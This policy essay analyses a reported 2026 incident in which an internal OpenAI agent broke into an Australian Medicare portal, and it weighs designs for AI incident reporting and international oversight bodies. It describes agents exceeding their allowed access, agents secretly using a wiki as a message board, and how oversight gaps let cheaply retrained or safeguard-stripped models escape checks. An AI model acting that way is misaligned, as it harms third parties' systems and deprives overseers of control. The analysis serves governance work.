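A 2026 case shows what happens when only the developer can see what its agents do. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages, reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent got the server to carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent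 hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September. The table lists each delay, in Australian time, and a duty that could have shortened it.

| Delay | Length | Duty that could have shortened it | Who would hold the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI documented it | Up to 54 days | Monitor internal agents while they work | OpenAI |
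| From OpenAI's record until its email | At least 29 days | Notify the affected party by a fixed deadline, even with incomplete facts | OpenAI |
| From the email until staff saw it | Almost 36 hours | Staff a national contact point at all hours | The Australian government |
| From then until the national cyber agency heard | 4 days | Pass on reports before confirming them | Services Australia |
| From then until the AI Safety Institute heard | Another 4 days | Tell the AI specialists at the same time as the cyber agency | Services Australia |

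A reporting duty alone would not have shortened the longest delay, because OpenAI discovered the breach only in a review of old tests that it began after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has since told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company monitors models in training in real time. This allowed it to warn New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. At that speed, Services Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 21 June.

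OpenAI chose to wait 29 days before sending the email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts". A five-day deadline would have brought the email forward to 17 August. OpenAI might have had less to say by then, but Services Australia needed only the portal's address and a description of the flaw to start work.

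OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found it in a daily check the following afternoon. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber agency) at 5.26 p.m. and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. It rated the impact as low. The AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September, when a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told it.

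The delays mattered because the flaw stayed open until the portal went offline, 34 days after OpenAI had documented it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its first exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is right, a flaw could be exploited while a report about it sits in an inbox for 36 hours.

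A legal deadline for the agency would not have guaranteed a faster response. Services Australia already has one for breaches of personal data. But according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, auditors found that it processed only 27% of confirmed breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025.

### What the inquiry has found

Kwon agreed before Parliament's committee on AI on 6 October that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is probably the most important finding for anyone designing a monitoring body. Services Australia's own logs, which staff searched after the warning, had not led anyone to the intruder in the previous 12 weeks.

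The hearing also showed that the Medicare breach was one of many cases, as OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. With help from its own models, it was searching about 50 petabytes of records on around 7,000 chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, searching this one company's records for a year would cost over $180 million. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the review goes back to tests from November 2025.

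Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches and acknowledged that, at the time, they could choose whether to give notice, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

A separate government review produced 18 recommendations, all of which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted on 10 November. He told reporters that they included mandatory reporting by companies, but the relevant recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Even so, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)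 reports that the government plans a bill in 2027 and a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly". The government has not published the full review, for what Albanese suggested were national security reasons, so outsiders can't yet compare the recommendations with the evidence behind them.

### Incidents as something to count

Incident reporting has a clearer boundary than any other part of deployment monitoring. A law can define an event, set a reporting deadline that runs from when the developer learns of it, and name the person who must report it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, already lists the Medicare breach as incident 1707, dated 18 June 2026. The date in Australia was 19 June, but a convention about time zones would settle the difference. Investigators need only the records of the event, and nobody has to agree on the purpose of a billion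 conversations.

Incidents therefore pass the first test once a definition exists, since outsiders can identify and count them. Incidents caused by a developer's own agents also pass the second, because few companies run the most capable models. Harm from downloaded models fails the second test because the user may be impossible to trace. Evidence about incidents is only moderately independent, since the developer usually sends the first report. But the victim's server logs offer a separate check on that report, while usage logs have no such check. The EU already imposes a legal duty to answer, and Australia plans to do the same.

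The IAEA has handled emergencies in roughly this way for decades. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, describes its Incident and Emergency Centre, which spreads information quickly in a nuclear crisis and lets countries ask for help. Wasil suggests that a similar body for AI could make sure that crisis channels work and that developers have emergency plans. Under a 1986 convention on early notification, the legal basis for the nuclear warnings, a state must report the nature, time and location of any accident whose radiation could seriously affect another state. Each member must also name a contact point that is available at all hours, which OpenAI's email needed.

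The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, such as two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

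| | IAEA emergency centre | EU serious-incident duties |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The state where the accident happens | The company that developed the model |
| Who receives the report | The IAEA and the states at risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Main purpose | Warning and assistance | Supervision of the developer |
| Penalty for silence | None from the centre | Possible fines |

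Neither arrangement would have been enough in the Medicare case. The convention covers only radiation, and even under an equivalent for AI, a government would have had nothing to pass on until OpenAI told it. Under the EU rules, a report would have gone to Brussels, not Canberra. It is also doubtful that the rules applied, because the model was internal, nobody was hurt and Australian ministers called the impact minor.

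### Missing reports and disputed definitions

Radiation can reveal a nuclear accident that a government is trying to hide. The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 only after detectors at a Swedish power plant picked up the fallout two days later. An AI agent that copies a file releases nothing that detectors abroad could pick up, so a company can keep the incident secret for longer.

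OpenAI was also slow to disclose another incident, in which its agents used a community-edited German website as a message board earlier in 2026. The company failed to disclose this for weeks, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). It acknowledged the incident in September after a press report, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also reported such incidents months after they happened.

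On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of models acting against their instructions or in other worrying ways. Any employee may flag an incident. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it sets no fixed deadline for complex cases, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The complex cases are often the ones with outside victims. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have counted as complex, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reported, and the Medicare breach presumably would have too. A law should instead require the earliest notice when someone outside the company is at risk.

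The number of reports also depends on how hard a company looks. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations may mean that its agents behave worse than Anthropic's, that it searched more thoroughly, or both. If the duty to report begins when a developer becomes aware of an incident, a developer that never searches its records has nothing to report. Heavy penalties could further discourage companies from looking. Australia is considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, and legal protection for those that report promptly. Without that protection, a company's lawyers might advise it to investigate for as long as possible before notifying anyone.

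Governments have reasons to keep quiet too. While Services Australia was investigating, its security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. He may have wanted time to repair the portal, but a reporting system needs a limit on such requests.

The parties can also disagree about whether there was an incident. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agents' contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". One of those sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute. OpenAI would not have had to report this attempt under a rule that covers only successful intrusions, but it would have had to write a second report about the same night if the rule also covered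 near misses, as one of the 18 recommendations suggests.

### National regulators and agents that cross borders

The case for leaving monitoring to existing regulators is persuasive for most everyday harm. A medical regulator knows what a safe dose is and can order a hospital to stop using a model. In the Medicare case, only the Australian authorities could take the portal offline, and only Australian law could make Services Australia respond to email faster. An international body could have done neither, and setting one up would have taken years of negotiation. Wasil's own account of the IAEA, which can inspect but not punish, gives little reason to expect that such a body would have stronger powers.

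But an agent can work on one country's servers and break into another's within minutes. The Medicare breach began in an American company's test, which Australia had no power to inspect. No health regulator would have been watching either, because the agent harmed no patient. When a company has to warn more than 100 organisations around the world, each national regulator sees only the cases on its own territory, and the company may face a different form and deadline in every country. Small states may have no AI specialists to read the report, and the incident channel between Washington and Beijing doesn't help them.

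This is a good argument for an international body that passes on warnings, but a poor one for a body that monitors use. The warning body could keep a list of national contact points, agree on a common reporting form, and send each report to every country it concerned. It would not need access to ordinary conversations, and national regulators would keep the power to investigate and fine. Its members could start with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, such as unauthorised access by a developer's own agent to a system in another country, and add near misses once reports began to arrive.

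If such a body had existed in August, OpenAI could have sent it a short notice on the 12th, and an official on duty in Canberra could have had the portal taken offline that week.

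## What happens where separate bodies meet?

A warning body that received OpenAI's notice in August would have learned that an agent had broken into a Medicare portal, but not which version of the model the agent ran on or whether anyone had tested that version. If separate institutions handled compute accounting, model evaluation and deployment monitoring, the warning body would have to get that information from two of them.

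There is not yet a working example of such an arrangement in AI governance. An analysis of more than a hundred AI institutions, summarised in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), found them only weakly differentiated by function. The example below is therefore hypothetical.

Suppose a group of countries sets up three bodies by treaty. A compute registry records every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP before it starts. An evaluation body tests a checkpoint of each registered model and lists the models with dangerous skills. A deployment monitor receives usage summaries and incident reports for the models on that list. All three bodies are competent, and developers follow the rules as written.

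### From registration to a modified copy

The developer registers a 58-day run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a data centre with 100,000 chips, like the one in the earlier example. The registry is responsible at this point and can compare the declared total with the chips and hours available. The EU imposes a similar duty to report. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The registry needs advice from the evaluators on whether its threshold is still at the right level.

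The evaluation body learns from the registry entry to expect a model. The developer sends a frozen checkpoint, and evaluators give it 300 attempts at breaking into a simulated company network. All 300 fail, so the model stays off the list. The evaluators record the file's hash, but the registry has no hash to compare it with, because the weights did not exist when the developer registered the run. Neither body has therefore established that the tested file came from the registered run, and a less honest developer could have sent a weaker model.

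Two months later the developer trains the model further on computer security problems. This takes 10²⁵ FLOP, 5% of the original computation, and less than three days on the same chips. The new version breaks into the simulated network in six of ten attempts, but nobody outside the company knows. The registry has no entry because the run was a tenth of its threshold. The evaluators' report describes the old checkpoint, and nobody has sent them the new one. The monitor isn't watching because the model isn't on the list. All three bodies have done what their rules require, and none is responsible for the new version.

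Such a gain from 5% more training is realistic. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip hours to train its V3 model, according to the company's paper, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). It then built R1, a model with much stronger reasoning, on the same base. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 512 chips ran for about 198 hours to train a precursor and about 80 hours to train R1 itself, and that preparing data took another 5,000 chip hours. The total is about 147,000 chip hours, or 5.3% of the figure for V3, excluding early experiments on a smaller model.

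European law would not treat the new version as a new model either. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original developer is always part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer still has to manage the model's risks, but it has to notice the change on its own.

The company next puts 2,000 agents to work on its own software, all running the new version. The monitor should be responsible for this, but it needs an up-to-date list from the evaluators to know that these agents matter, and figures from the registry to know how much computing power they use. The registry records only the computing power used for training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds the same gap in the European, American and British schemes, whose thresholds all concern training compute and attach no duty to running a model. The Commission's FAQ does treat internal use as placing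 a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU, but agents that write research code may meet neither condition.

One of the agents breaks into a supplier's server. The supplier complains to the monitor, which asks the evaluators whether the model could have done it. Their report shows that the model failed 300 times out of 300. The out-of-date test is now worse than no test, because the developer can cite it as evidence that the model could not have broken in.

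The developer then releases the weights. The evaluation body must check a model before release, but it has a report under this model's name and has not been told about a later version. Uploading a file takes almost no computation, so the registry has nothing to record. The monitor loses access to usage logs as people start running their own copies. In the EU, a developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk keeps all its duties.

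Finally, a small firm in another treaty country rents 64 chips for a day and trains the model to stop refusing harmful requests. This takes about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.001% of the computation that went into the model. A day is a high estimate, since *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safeguards. None of the three bodies has a rule that applies to the firm.

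The EU's rule would not help much. A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes legally responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The firm's 64 chips would take about 87 years to do that much computation. Past that threshold, the firm would take on all the duties for a systemic-risk model at once, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

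Hacker and Holweg have proposed sorting modifications by kind instead. Their scheme, described in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), counts minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, but reinforcement learning from feedback and removing a model's restrictions as substantial. That would probably cover the foreign firm. But a registry couldn't apply the rule using compute figures, because someone would have to examine what the training did to the model.

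### Findings that trigger other findings

In the invented treaty, a registry entry starts an evaluation, and a bad evaluation starts the monitoring. In the other direction, incidents should lead to new tests, and test results should change the registry's threshold. Because each body acts on another's findings, a body that receives none has no reason to investigate.

Separate bodies back one another up only if each can start work without the others. Suppose each of the three bodies has a 60% chance of spotting the new hacking skill if it can open an inquiry whenever it likes. If their chances are independent, at least one will spot it 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). If each must instead wait for the one before it, and monitoring starts only when all three steps succeed, the chance falls to 22% (0.6³). In practice the chances would not be independent, because all three bodies rely on the developer's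 records, but making them wait for one another would still remove the backup.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* offers a partial answer. Under its proposal for a multilateral inspection system, chips would produce routine logs, and any of four events would prompt closer inspection:

- a pattern of computation that doesn't fit the declared work
- a missing report
- a credible complaint from a third party
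- a training run above an agreed threshold

In the invented case, the supplier's complaint would have brought inspectors to the developer whatever the old test's result. An undeclared training run would probably have done so too. The 5% run might not have. The proposal would require logs for runs well below the frontier, so it would leave a record, but if the developer declared it honestly, nothing about it would look unusual. None of the four events is a change in what the model can do.

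A fifth trigger could be a large difference in test scores between versions, but it would work only if somebody tested the new version, and nobody did. Retesting on a fixed schedule would be cruder but more reliable. If evaluators had retested every large model in use each quarter, they would have found the new skill about a month after the training, though the agents could still have done damage in that month.

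### Reasons to keep the bodies apart

The three tasks require different staff. A registry needs auditors and chip engineers, an evaluation body needs people who can build a hard hacking test, and a monitor needs incident investigators who are on call at night. If one director ran all three, they would have to choose among these groups in every budget.

Separation also limits how much any one office learns. The registry can work without seeing a model's weights, and the evaluators don't need customers' messages. A spy in the registry would learn how many chips a country has but not how its models perform. Such limits matter more for AI than for most weapons. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that inspectors can count explosives without making them less useful, whereas cyber weapons get almost all their value from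 secrecy. A file that describes exactly which attacks a model can carry out is nearly as sensitive as the model.

The best argument for separate bodies is that one can fail without the others failing too. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, warn that a central institution can be brittle. Lobbyists need to win over only one body, and if a flagship agency fails publicly, it may discredit better proposals that come later. An agency that survives without achieving anything can be worse, because it blocks replacements. With three bodies, lobbyists could capture the evaluation office without affecting the chip counts.

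Governments may also find it easier to join three small treaties than one large one. The United States and China might both accept a chip registry while refusing to let foreigners read reports on how their companies use AI. With a single agency, they would have to accept or reject the whole package. Large packages also take longer to negotiate. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while a much broader round that began in 1986 among 125 countries took 91 months.

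### Reasons to join them

Joint bodies could keep a single record of each model. In the invented case, the developer might describe the 5% run to the registry as routine maintenance and to its customers as a major upgrade in security skills. Both descriptions could be defensible, and with three separate files, nobody would compare them.

Cihon and colleagues add that separate organisations compete for the same scarce machine learning experts, and that poorer countries and civil society groups struggle to attend every forum. They also describe how one regime's solution can create a problem for another when the two work separately. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the change created a problem for climate negotiators. Countries took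 almost three decades to agree on an amendment to the protocol.

A compute registry could cause similar trouble. If registration is a burden, developers have a reason to keep the registered run small and rely more on later training or longer reasoning during use. The registry's figures would improve while the evaluators and the monitor got more work. An agency responsible for the whole process would have less reason to count the smaller runs as a success.

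Some of the arguments for separation are also weaker than they first appear. Powerful governments and companies can afford to send people to three bodies and lobby all of them, as Cihon and colleagues acknowledge. The secrecy argument holds only if each body can do its work with just its own part of the information, and the evaluators in the invented case could not.

### Four remedies

The table compares four ways of dealing with the gaps in the invented case.

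| Gap | Common identifiers and a duty to notify | Separate bodies with a joint inspectorate | One agency with departments | International monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested file may not come from the registered run | Mostly closed | Closed if inspectors check | Closed if departments compare files | Moves inside the monopoly |
| Further training adds skills | Closed if the developer reports it | Open until something looks wrong | Open unless the rules change | Moves inside the monopoly |
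| Agents run inside the company | Monitor knows about them but can't check | Closed after a complaint | Partly closed | Moves inside the monopoly |
| Release on the strength of an old test | Closed | Partly closed | Closed if departments compare versions | Closed while the weights stay secret |
| Modification by a firm abroad | Open | Mostly open | Mostly open | Closed for new models only |

**Common identifiers** would record each model's lineage. The registry would give the planned model a number, the developer would add a hash for each checkpoint, and every later version would get its own number that points to its parent. The developer would have to notify all three bodies of internal use, release, incidents, and further training above, say, 1% of the original computation. The 1% would have to be cumulative, or a developer could do five runs of 0.9% without notifying anyone. In the invented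 case, the evaluators would hear about the 10²⁵ FLOP run and ask for the new version. Their old report would stay attached to the old number, so the developer couldn't use it for the release.

An identifier could also include the amount of compute used to train the original model. Without that figure, a firm that modifies the model can't easily tell whether it has passed the EU's threshold of one-third of that compute. But the firm abroad can delete the identifier, and its modified weights would no longer match the recorded hash. The system also can't reveal training that the developer doesn't report.

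Testing every new version may be slow, so evaluators could try to assess the training method as well. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that one checkpoint doesn't describe the next version of a fine-tuned model, and proposes "recipe cards" that state how often a training recipe produces a model that misses its criteria. An auditor would check a card by repeating the training. This takes minutes to hours of computation for the small recipes in the paper, but repeating the developer's 5% run even once would take 100,000 chips almost three days. The auditor would also need the training data, which is among the company's most closely guarded secrets.

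A joint inspectorate would leave the three bodies in place and give them a shared team with the right to read all their files and enter the company. Any of the three could call it in. After the supplier's complaint, inspectors could compare the agents' version with the tested one and find the extra training, and nobody could say it was another office's job. But they would arrive after the break-in, and their access would give spies a single place to look, which separation was supposed to prevent. Governments could limit this risk by opening files only for a specific case and recording every request in a tamper-evident log, a safeguard that *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends for enforcement generally.

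The EU comes closest to having one agency. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission alone enforces the rules for these models, through its AI Office. Compute notifications, evaluation documents and incident reports therefore all go to the same institution. The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This lets it change a model's legal status in response to a worrying finding about capabilities, without another body's consent.

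Yet the EU's single enforcer still uses the definitions that miss the invented developer's 5% run and the firm abroad. A merger can move information faster, but it can't fix a rule that requires the wrong information. Departments within one organization can also fail to talk to each other, as OpenAI's teams did before the Hugging Face breach. And a single agency may have to balance conflicting purposes. The IAEA has a mandate to both promote and inspect, and Belfield's AI agency would have a similar one.

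None of these three remedies does much about the firm abroad. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying states, which could at least oblige the firm's government to have a law on dangerous modifications, but officials would still have to detect a one-day job on 64 chips.

The **international monopoly** would remove most of the organisations that need watching. Emery-Xu and colleagues take the idea from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, the American study behind the Baruch Plan. The report unanimously concluded that a system based on inspecting rival nations offered no prospect of security. It proposed international control of uranium and thorium, starting with the mines. For AI, one international body would control the supply of advanced chips and develop the most powerful models itself. Inspectors would then only need to check that nobody else had a very large cluster, without examining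 the purpose of each country's training runs.

Historical evidence supports Emery-Xu and colleagues' doubts about inspections. They list arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and find no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. They don't count the 1972 ban on biological weapons as an exception because the major powers had nuclear weapons instead and the treaty included no verification. This is a serious problem for the other three remedies if they are meant to cover military AI, but less so when they apply to companies, which governments can fine and inspect under their own laws.

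But the monopoly has no successful precedent either, since the 1946 plan failed. States would have to give up developing a technology they may consider vital to their defence. If a few governments captured the body, they could exclude everyone else from its benefits, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect poorer countries to be especially wary. One safeguard they suggest is to build the data centres where any major power could destroy them. They conclude that it is too early to say whether a monopoly would be more feasible than the alternatives.

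In the invented case, the monopoly would presumably keep the weights, so the firm abroad would have nothing new to modify. A leak would remove much of that protection. With 1,000 chips, the original training run would take almost 16 years, but someone with the stolen weights could repeat the 5% run in under ten months.

The monopoly would also have to train its models further and run agents on its own software, as the developer did. Its staff could misjudge a new version, and its agents could break into someone's server. Outsiders would be even less able to detect such failures than at a private company, because no rival or national regulator would have comparable models or expertise. The member states would therefore still need an evaluation body and a monitor that the monopoly didn't control, and would have to decide what each could demand from it.
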